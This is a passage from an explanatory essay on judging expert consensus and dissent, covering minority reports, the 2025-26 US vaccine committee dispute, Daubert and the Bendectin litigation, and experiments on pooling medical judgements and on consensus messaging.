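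The 35 per cent figure also needs to be compared with the share of all pandemic experts who had campaigned for elimination. If that share was 10 per cent, a core group chosen at random would have had about four campaigners, and the 14 it actually had would be very hard to explain by chance. If it was 30 per cent, a random group would have had about 12. Kepp and colleagues gave good grounds for suspicion, but they would have needed to poll the field to show how unrepresentative the panel was. Their proposal about disclosure is sensible whether or not the panel was representative, since readers can discount a campaigner's vote only if they know about the campaign.

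### Publishing the minority's reasons

A panel whose members must agree on every sentence tends to publish only what nobody objects to. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The panel could not agree on how much to add in case the polar ice sheets started flowing faster, so it left that out of the range. Its next report, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, uses the 2007 report as an example of how consensus can hide information. Outsiders could not tell how many of the scientists expected a much larger rise.

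Dang proposes that a scientific group that cannot agree should publish a majority report together with a signed minority report. Readers would see the reasons on both sides and where the majority's case is weakest. She compares this to the US Supreme Court, whose justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a good dissent makes the author of the majority opinion refine that opinion. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk similarly argues that the prospect of a public dissent would discourage scientific committees from overstating or understating how certain the evidence is.

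Allowing minority reports may also keep a group together. In the Many Smiles Collaboration, psychologists from 21 laboratories tested whether smiling makes people feel happier. Some members believed in the effect and others doubted it, so they agreed at the start that anyone who still disagreed at the end could publish a dissent alongside the main paper. Nobody needed to, because the main text covered the remaining disagreements.

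The NIH programme also allowed minority reports, but according to Dang only three appeared among more than 160 statements. If each panel had 12 members who judged independently, that rate implies that each member had less than a 1 in 600 chance of dissenting. So much agreement on contentious medical questions is hard to believe, since about one in fifteen scientists in the poll by Vickers and his colleagues did not endorse even the claim that a virus causes covid. Many members with doubts probably thought them too minor for a separate report, or did not want to hold up, late at night, a text that everyone else had accepted.

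In January 1997 an NIH panel concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending mammograms to every woman in her forties, and a minority report argued for screening. The US Senate passed a resolution in favour of screening by 98 votes to 0, and within about two months the National Cancer Institute recommended it. American advice today is closer to the minority's view than to the panel's, though this doesn't show that the panel misread the evidence it had. Women in 1997 could make a better decision if they knew that people who had heard the same evidence disagreed.

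Critics worry that minority reports would give fringe opinions an official platform. Dang answers that a group whose members respond to reasons and want the truth is unlikely to produce a fringe report, but whether a group has such members depends on who picks them. She accepts a more serious objection, that companies or political groups could use minority reports to delay action. She suggests that all reports be signed, and thinks the model may not suit a field that special interests have already captured. Signatures help, but readers also need to know how many members dissented and how the majority replies.

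### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines for more than 60 years. Before 2025, the committee usually spent a year or two studying the disease and the vaccine's safety and effectiveness before a vaccine was approved, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*. Representatives of doctors' organisations and health departments took part. The committee's advice affected whether insurers and public programmes would pay for a vaccine.

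In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued it, that it had become a "rubber stamp" for new vaccines, and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years, but his reasons can still be judged on their merits. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest fell from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. The committee did approve most vaccines, but it considered only those that regulators had licensed or were about to license, so even a strict committee would be expected to approve most of them.

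Kennedy's first appointees included Martin Kulldorff, co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, as chair, and Robert Malone, the mRNA researcher whom opponents of covid vaccines cite. In 2025 the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and left covid vaccination to individual decision. In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns. The three who voted no sided with most American paediatric organisations. A minority report from them would have given the field's majority view, so a minority report shows only how a panel is divided.

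In January 2026 the CDC went further and recommended vaccinating every child against 11 diseases, down from 17. Officials said this would bring the United States closer to other rich countries, particularly Denmark, and help rebuild trust. Opponents replied that Denmark is a small country with free health care and good records, where a missed infection is less likely.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, put the January changes, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members on hold while the case continues. He found that Kennedy had probably broken a federal law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and called some of the appointees "distinctly unqualified" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). He also criticised the government for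 skipping the usual screening of new members and for changing the childhood schedule without consulting the committee (Groom Law Group, *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations*).

Murphy (2026) ruled on procedure in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In the opening lines, he conceded that history is full of "once-universal truths that have since come under scrutiny", but called science, in Carl Sagan's words, "the best we have".

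The government argues that the committee only gives advice, which has no effect until the CDC's director adopts it. In the *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), its lawyers also say they had asked the judge to suspend only as many appointments as needed to restore balance. Jaffe (2026), a lawyer who opposes the ruling, argues more broadly in the blog post *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge* that the law leaves decisions to officials, so the director may reject the committee's advice and need not wait for it. That is a serious argument about who has the power to decide, but it gives no reason to think the decisions were medically right.

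The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. Raymond reports that at a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer said the order had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might block any new appointees too. The committee had cancelled two meetings since March. The chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to prevent. The medical groups' lawyer answered that keeping the 13 off the committee protected public health.

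Medical societies have meanwhile issued their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes a schedule that the academy approves itself and bases on a continuing review of the research. *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* (Landi, 2026) reports that several organisations published recommendations for the winter's flu and covid vaccines on 2 September because they thought the federal process had broken down and left a gap. Brown (2026) found in *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* that some paediatricians now send parents to websites other than the CDC's. In August, however, President Trump signed an executive order calling for children to get their shots at separate visits, and Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members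 for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that Kennedy was recruiting for a different vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024.

For decades American parents could treat the CDC's vaccine schedule as a good summary of specialist opinion. Since 2025 the medical societies have been a better guide, because they represent several specialties and the health secretary cannot replace their leaders. Jaffe calls them trade groups, and they do have interests, but paediatricians' income cannot explain why health agencies in countries with quite different medical systems also consider the vaccines safe.

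Those agencies do not all recommend the same schedule. British babies normally get their first hepatitis B vaccine at eight weeks, unless the mother is infected. American specialists have favoured vaccinating at birth because it protects babies whose mothers' infections the health system has missed. Someone could therefore think that Kennedy's committee was badly chosen and still regard a later first dose as reasonable in a country that reliably tests pregnant women. Experts agree much more firmly on the vaccine's safety than on when each country should give it.

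### General acceptance and the Daubert criteria

Judges and jurors are laypeople who must decide cases even when experts disagree. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that James Frye, a murder defendant, could not use a lie detector test based on his blood pressure because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many American courts adopted general acceptance as a requirement for scientific evidence, and some states, including New York and Illinois, still apply it.

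The Frye rule spares judges from assessing the science, but they still have to decide which field's acceptance counts. Most polygraph examiners, for example, accept the polygraph, while many psychologists do not. The rule also excludes a sound new method until most specialists accept it.

The Supreme Court replaced the rule in federal courts in 1993, in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Merrell, the manufacturer, had withdrawn it in 1983 after many parents sued over birth defects. The families of two boys, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, had eight experts who relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of data on human births. The lower courts excluded them because published studies of more than 130,000 patients had found no link. The Supreme Court told judges to ask instead whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested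 four signs of this:

- Scientists can test the claim, and have done so.
- It has been through peer review and publication.
- The method has a known rate of error.
- The relevant scientists generally accept it.

Consensus thus became one consideration among several. This should help a dissenter with a good method, but in practice judges became stricter. Miller, in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, explains that either side can ask the judge to exclude the other's experts before trial. Plaintiffs who lose their experts often lose the case before it reaches a jury.

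The boys' families lost again in 1995, when the appeals court held that they had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug multiplies a risk by *r*, then out of every *r* cases among people who took it, one would have happened anyway and *r* − 1 are due to the drug. The chance that the drug caused a particular case is therefore

(*r* − 1) / *r*

which is above one half only if *r* is above 2. (This assumes that nothing else is known about the case.) A drug that raised the risk by 50 per cent would cause a third of the cases among its users, yet none of those users could prove by such figures that it had probably harmed them. A regulator might still be right to ban it.

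### An agreement that Miller would not rely on

From the mid-1980s, courts increasingly ruled against the plaintiffs in Bendectin cases, partly because scientists now agreed that the drug did not cause birth defects. Miller argues that this agreement was not knowledge-based because it lacked converging evidence and social diversity, two of the three conditions he set out for laypeople to use in judging a consensus.

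Most of the studies of human births between 1981 and 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. The animal studies were much more mixed. Of nine from 1981 to 1988, three found no harm, four found some and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* that they were not convinced the drug was safe. But courts were starting to refuse animal evidence, and researchers largely stopped producing it. According to Miller, the consensus was therefore an agreement among epidemiologists that prevailed because judges preferred their kind of evidence. The courts then cited this agreement as independent support, although they had helped to create it.

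Miller argues that scientific agreement about Bendectin gave the judges no extra reason to believe the drug was safe, so they should have relied on the studies themselves. He does not claim that the drug was harmful, that the evidence of its safety was too weak, or that the courts reached the wrong verdicts.

Miller is right that the courts affected which studies researchers carried out, and a judge who counts scientists' agreement as evidence should ask whether legal rulings helped to produce it. But the different kinds of evidence seem to agree more than he allows. Animal tests often use very high doses, and he notes that they predict far more birth defects than occur in people, so a few positive results are unsurprising for a harmless drug. The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, whose history of the case Miller uses, also pointed to the trend in birth defects over time. If Bendectin had been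 causing many of them, the rate should have fallen after doctors stopped prescribing it, but it did not. Direct evidence about women who took the drug also deserves more weight than evidence from rats, whichever discipline collected it.

In 1994 Paul McKeigue and colleagues pooled 27 studies of human births. Women who had taken Bendectin were 0.95 times as likely as other women to have a baby with a malformation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. One of the researchers, Steven Lamm, had been Merrell's expert in the Daubert case, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Canadian doctors, who did not answer to American courts, prescribed the same combination of ingredients throughout. In 2013, long after the lawsuits had ended, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the combination again. The agreement about Bendectin outlasted the pressure, so by Miller's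 test it is more likely to rest on knowledge than it appeared to in 1990.

William McBride, an Australian obstetrician and one of the plaintiffs' experts, had an unusually good record as a dissenter because he had been among the first to warn, in 1961, that thalidomide caused birth defects. He later said the same of Bendectin, but in 1993 a medical tribunal found that he had falsified data in a study of a different drug. A juror who judged him only by his record on thalidomide would have trusted him too much.

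### Doctors who follow a minority

Malpractice courts ask whether a doctor acted reasonably, so they do not have to decide which treatment is best. In many American states, doctors have a defence if a respectable minority of the profession would have done the same. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court set out a version of this defence in 1992, in the case of a surgeon whose use of a tourniquet had allegedly damaged a patient's leg. It held that when competent authorities are divided, a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that a "considerable number" of respected specialists recommend.

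It is unclear how many specialists make up a responsible body of opinion. In 1995 an English court accepted that 11 surgeons, out of more than 1,000 in the relevant specialties, could be one. Two years later the House of Lords added that the opinion must be logically defensible. In 1977 the Texas Supreme Court rejected counting altogether in a patient's suit over an emphysema operation that few surgeons performed. It asked instead what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

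The Texas approach seems better for judging an individual doctor, since eleven surgeons can all follow the same bad practice. But all these rules allow some departures from the majority view, because the majority is sometimes wrong and doctors would be slow to improve on standard practice if every departure from it made them liable. A patient considering a nonstandard treatment should still hear that most specialists would advise something else.

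Counting the specialists who agree with a doctor gives the least protection to the first doctors to try a new treatment, because nobody else has adopted it yet. John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor whom a disciplinary committee fined for treating ulcers with antibiotics, could not have pointed to a considerable number of specialists who agreed with him, though he was largely right. A doctor in that position today can run a controlled trial with an ethics committee's approval and the patients' consent, which also produces evidence that might persuade other doctors.

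## Experiments on pooling judgements and reporting dissent

Experimenters can ask experts questions whose answers are already on record, such as whether a lump in an old X-ray turned out to be cancer. They can count how often the majority was right, which nobody can do in an unresolved dispute. Other experimenters test what readers conclude when told that experts agree or disagree.

### When the majority beats the best doctor

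Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76 per cent of women with breast cancer for more tests, and 34 per cent of women without it. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and treated their separate readings as votes. The majority vote caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the average radiologist, and it also did better than the best radiologist in the group. Most of the gain came from the first nine readers.

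The majority did well even though the radiologists' mistakes were far from independent. If five average radiologists made unrelated mistakes, their majority would catch 91 per cent of cancers and recall 21 per cent of healthy women. The real groups of five did worse, evidently because some images mislead most radiologists. They caught 86 per cent of cancers when the researchers held false alarms at about 34 per cent.

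Wolf and colleagues also tried recalling a woman for more tests whenever the share of readers voting for recall passed a chosen threshold, not necessarily one half. A low threshold lets a minority of readers trigger a recall, which makes sense when missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

A group's majority judgement is not always more accurate than that of its best member. In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, groups did better than their best doctor only if the members were about equally accurate, whether the group adopted the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's.

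Whether the best of three independent doctors should accept being outvoted depends on how accurate the other two are. Suppose the best is right 80 per cent of the time. If the other two are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83 per cent of the time, so the best doctor should defer to it. If they are each right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time, and the best doctor should decide alone. The majority and the best doctor are equally accurate when the other two are each right two times in three. Each of their votes then has odds of 2 to 1 of being right, and two agreeing votes multiply to 4 to 1, the same as the best doctor's odds.

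A dissenter can therefore be right to hold out against two colleagues, but only with a much better record than theirs. Outsiders usually don't have access to these records. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in images of the lower spine. It recommends pooling judgements when nobody knows how good each reader is, because the group still does better than its average member.

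Pooling can even make up for a lack of specialist training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined ranked lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students had submitted online. Individuals had the correct diagnosis in their top three 62.5 per cent of the time, and groups of nine did 85.6 per cent of the time. Groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. This doesn't justify people judging questions outside their training, since the non-specialists were trained in medicine and the cases were of kinds that doctors already understood.

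Ranked lists also preserve information that a plain vote loses. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a scoring rule that gives a doctor's first choice 1 point, the second choice half a point, and so on. Suppose two of five doctors rank disease A first, the other three each rank a different disease first, and all five rank disease B second. B wins with 2.5 points to A's 2, although no doctor ranked it first. Similarly, a poll that asks scientists only for their favourite theory would miss one that they all ranked second.

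### Experts who usually agree with others

A layperson without track records might still learn something from how often an expert sides with colleagues. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proved that, under certain conditions, people who agree with others more often are also right more often. If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *q* and the other with probability *p*, they agree with probability

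*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

Agreement with colleagues is a sign of a doctor's accuracy only in a field that is right more often than not. If a typical colleague is right 70 per cent of the time, a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with that colleague in 62 per cent of cases, and a doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree in 54 per cent. If the typical colleague is right only 40 per cent of the time, the better doctor will agree in 44 per cent of cases and the worse one in 48 per cent.

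Kurvers and colleagues tested in four sets of data whether people who agreed more with others were also right more often. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists, 0.84 for forecasters of political events, and 0.84 for people guessing which of two cities was larger. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.) Twenty or thirty decisions were enough to identify the better judges.

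So a scientist who rejects the consensus on one subject after another is probably a poor judge. The result is much less useful for deciding a single question. Agreement with others was correlated with accuracy only in cases where the majority was right, which Kurvers and colleagues call "kind", and not in the "wicked" cases where it was wrong. Nobody can tell which cases are kind and which are wicked without knowing the answers. To apply the result, a layperson would also need to see each expert's verdicts on many questions, but most people have heard of a dissenter only because of a single question.

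Confidence doesn't identify the wicked cases either. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who had never met and took the answer of whichever was more confident. This beat the better of the two individuals when most people answered correctly, and did worse when most people were wrong. People were more confident in widely shared answers, whether or not those answers were true. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* found the same pattern among doctors who had judged the same cases twice, months apart. When a doctor's two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the more confident one helped on kind cases and hurt on wicked ones. A field's confidence is therefore poor evidence that its experts don't share a mistake.

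Discussion can help a group find the right answer when votes and confidence fail to identify it. In one puzzle, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only about 10 per cent correctly choose the vowel and the odd number. If five such people voted, the majority would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, reports that about 70 per cent succeed when groups talk it over, because people can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. Scientific disputes are rarely so easy to settle by argument, but the experiment shows why a dissenter deserves a hearing.

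### The answer that is more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can select a minority's answer without discussion. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes because Philadelphia is the state's big, famous city. Suppose everybody knows that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60 per cent would say yes if it were not. Suppose also that they start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and treat their own hunch as one draw from the crowd. Someone whose hunch is yes then thinks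 the chance that Philadelphia is the capital is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, and predicts a yes vote of (0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 60), or 78 per cent. The table shows the same calculations for people whose hunch is no.

| Answer | Share of people | Chance they give that Philadelphia is the capital | Yes vote they predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 20% | 66% |
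| Everyone | 100% | 44% on average | 73% on average |

People expect about 27 per cent to say no, and 40 per cent do. "No" is surprisingly popular, so the method correctly picks it even though most people said yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would say yes, which is more than anyone predicted, and the method would pick yes.

The method works because everyone's prediction of the vote lies between 60 and 90 per cent, while the actual vote is at one end of that range. Prelec and colleagues proved that the method always finds the best-supported answer in an infinitely large crowd of ideal reasoners, and that no rule using only people's votes and confidence can do so. Prelec told MIT News, in *Better wisdom from crowds*, that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

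Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48 per cent on American state capitals and by 14 per cent on general knowledge. When art professionals priced modern paintings, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional's judgement already reflected the fact that most paintings are cheap, so majority voting counted that fact repeatedly. The new method in effect classed a work as expensive if about a quarter of the professionals voted that it was.

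In the test closest to a scientific dispute, 25 dermatologists with an average of ten years' experience judged from photographs whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. Biopsies had already shown which ones were. The surprisingly popular answers matched the biopsies better than the majority's or the most confident dermatologists' answers did, after allowing for agreement by chance. But 80 images is a small sample. In the researchers' simulations with 50 questions and 30 people, the method's advantage over voting was statistically clear only about 40 per cent of the time.

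Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer when people vote. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried the method on football games, the 2018 American elections and basketball games. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts alongside those of the statistical website FiveThirtyEight.

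| Who predicted what | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Football, students with high quiz scores | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Elections, people with high quiz scores | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The method gained one to three points over the majority among people who knew the subject, which could easily be luck. It did worse than the majority (71.8 against 77.3 per cent) among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, though there were only about seven of them for each election. A coding error affected earlier results for self-described football experts, which Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*. The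 website's models, which used the evidence directly, did better than every way of counting these people's opinions.

### Why the method does not settle scientific disputes

Prelec and colleagues themselves give one reason for caution in using this method on a whole field to judge whether a few dissenting scientists are right. It finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so it will be wrong if that evidence misleads everyone. In 1975 few stomach specialists had any private reason to suspect bacteria, so no way of counting their opinions could have produced knowledge they lacked.

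The method also depends on the majority not knowing what the minority knows. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree, because they haven't heard about Harrisburg. In a long dispute, both sides know roughly how many people hold each view. If 95 per cent of a field accepts a theory and everyone predicts 95 per cent, neither answer is surprisingly popular. The method might help before specialists have shared what they know, but not once the majority has examined the minority's case.

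Careless answers cause more trouble for the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. In the covid poll by Vickers and his colleagues, 6.8 per cent of scientists did not endorse even the claim that a virus causes the disease. Nobody asked the scientists to predict the result, but suppose they had expected only 2 per cent not to endorse it. The doubters would then have been more than three times as numerous as expected, and the method would have picked their answer. On a nearly settled question, a few people who misread it or enjoy being contrary can therefore change the result.

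People can also cheat by predicting a low vote for their own side. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula that rewards honest answers, but a payment seems unlikely to outweigh a tobacco company's interest in the result. Respondents who have no idea what others think cause a milder problem. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT News that if everybody predicts an even split, the method reduces to majority voting.

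Asking for predictions may be more useful for choosing among experts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes a method that uses people's predictions of one another's forecasts to give more weight to those who seem to know more. It outperformed other ways of combining forecasts on 500 yes-or-no problems. A layperson can use a weak version of this test by asking whether a dissenter can explain why colleagues believe what they do. Marshall could point out that specialists had good evidence for acid and had looked for bacteria with the wrong stain. But conspiracy theorists can also explain why everyone else is wrong, so the dissenter's explanation has to be one that somebody can check.

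### What readers infer from two opposing experts

Most people learn about expert disagreement from the news, where reporters often quote one expert from each side. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether this misleads readers even when they know how many experts take each side. He told participants how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. Some participants saw only these numbers, while others also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

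Participants who read the comments saw less agreement overall, and in their ratings they distinguished less clearly between questions with and without a strong consensus. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus questions to guide government policy. Critics of journalism call such reporting false balance. The experiment is a strict test because participants had the correct numbers in front of them and could have ignored the comments.

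Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had found a similar effect in 2013 with the claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article giving both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts were divided, than people who read only the evidence against a link. Many British newspapers used the two-sided format after Wakefield's press conference.

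Koehler was asking how far the experts agreed, and one quotation from each side gives no information about that. The comments may not have misled everyone about the question itself, though, because a reader who finds the minority's argument convincing has some reason to think it less settled than the count suggests.

### Telling people how many experts agree

Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tested the opposite approach in the Czech Republic, measuring both beliefs and behaviour. They surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90 per cent trusted the covid vaccines. In a sample of 2,101 members of the public, nine in ten underestimated this figure, and the most common guess was 50 per cent. The researchers told a randomly chosen part of the sample the true figure and then followed everyone for nine months. Vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher among the people who received this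 nearly free message, and the gap lasted.

Only about a quarter of the doctors who received the questionnaire answered, so 90 per cent may be too high. But even if 60 per cent of the others trusted the vaccines, the overall figure would be 68 per cent, still well above the public's usual guess.

Most experiments on consensus messages have measured beliefs instead, and found smaller effects. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 of them, on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. They measured effects as *g*, the difference between the average answers of people who saw the message and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). *g* was 0.55 for estimates of how far scientists agree and 0.12 for belief in the scientific claim itself. So the average person who saw a message gave a higher estimate of agreement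 than 71 per cent of those who had not, but believed the claim more strongly than only 55 per cent of them. Too few of the experiments were on vaccines to draw a separate conclusion about them.

Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found much the same with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling them that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and their beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action. A more recent American experiment by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, with 13,544 people, suggests that climate messages in general have little more effect. Six of the ten widely cited approaches they tested changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none clearly increased donations to environmental causes.

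Even the larger effect, on estimates of agreement, is partly an artefact, because someone who has just read "97 per cent" can repeat the number when asked what percentage of scientists agree, without believing it.

### The gateway belief model and its critics

The best-known theory of consensus messages is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015. In this model, learning that scientists agree changes people's own beliefs about the issue, such as whether humans are warming the climate and how worrying that is, and those beliefs then increase support for action. In the original experiment, with 1,104 Americans, messages about the climate consensus raised participants' estimates of agreement among scientists by about 13 percentage points on average.

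Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that the paper had left out the most important comparison, between people who saw the messages and the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Kahan argued that the paper's statistical model, which linked the steps through correlations, hid this lack of a significant effect. Causation could also run the other way, since accepting climate change may lead people to assume that scientists accept it too.

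Van der Linden and colleagues replied, and in 2019 reported a replication with 6,301 Americans that supported the model. The later, larger studies suggest that both sides were partly right. Hearing about a consensus changes people's own beliefs, but only slightly. In the 27 countries, beliefs changed at most about a fifth as much as perceived agreement did.

Kahan also expects people to reject a consensus that threatens their group's values, as they rejected well-qualified authors in his experiment on climate scientists. Levy argues that this could be sensible from their point of view, because people trust sources who seem competent and well-meaning, and once a subject is politicised, merely stating the scientific view can mark a speaker as belonging to the other side. He cites Kahan's finding that American conservatives who know more science and reason better are less likely to accept the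 consensus on climate change, which is hard to explain if ignorance is the problem.

In the 27 countries, the consensus message worked better on people with low trust in climate scientists and on people with right-wing views, mainly because they had underestimated the agreement by more. Levy's account alone would predict that the message backfires among people who distrust scientists, but it may still explain why their beliefs moved so little. Someone who thinks that scientists agree for political reasons can accept the 97 per cent figure and remain unconvinced, just as many opponents of vaccines accept that scientists agree about vaccines and remain unconvinced.

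### Reporting dissent in proportion

Together these experiments make a good case for telling people how many experts hold each view, rather than only quoting an expert from each side. They do not justify hiding dissent, since the Czech message increased vaccination even though it disclosed that one doctor in ten did not say they trusted the vaccines. Koehler's result suggests that a number alone may not undo the impression two opposing speakers leave, so a reporter who quotes a dissenter could also say how the majority answers the argument. That helps readers judge the argument as well as see how many experts accept it.

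Reporting dissent in proportion requires a sound count of expert opinion, from a poll rather than a signature list. The count must also be for the specific claim being reported, since doctors can agree that a vaccine is safe but disagree about who needs it.

These audience experiments cannot show which experts are right. A consensus message raises belief because people trust experts, so it would raise belief even if the experts were wrong. In 1975 a campaign could truthfully have told ulcer patients that nearly all specialists blamed acid and stress. If modern effect sizes applied, the patients would have become slightly surer of a theory that left out the main cause. If the campaign had graded the strength of the evidence along with giving the percentage, as medical guidelines grade theirs, patients would at least have learned that nobody had run a trial of the alternative.
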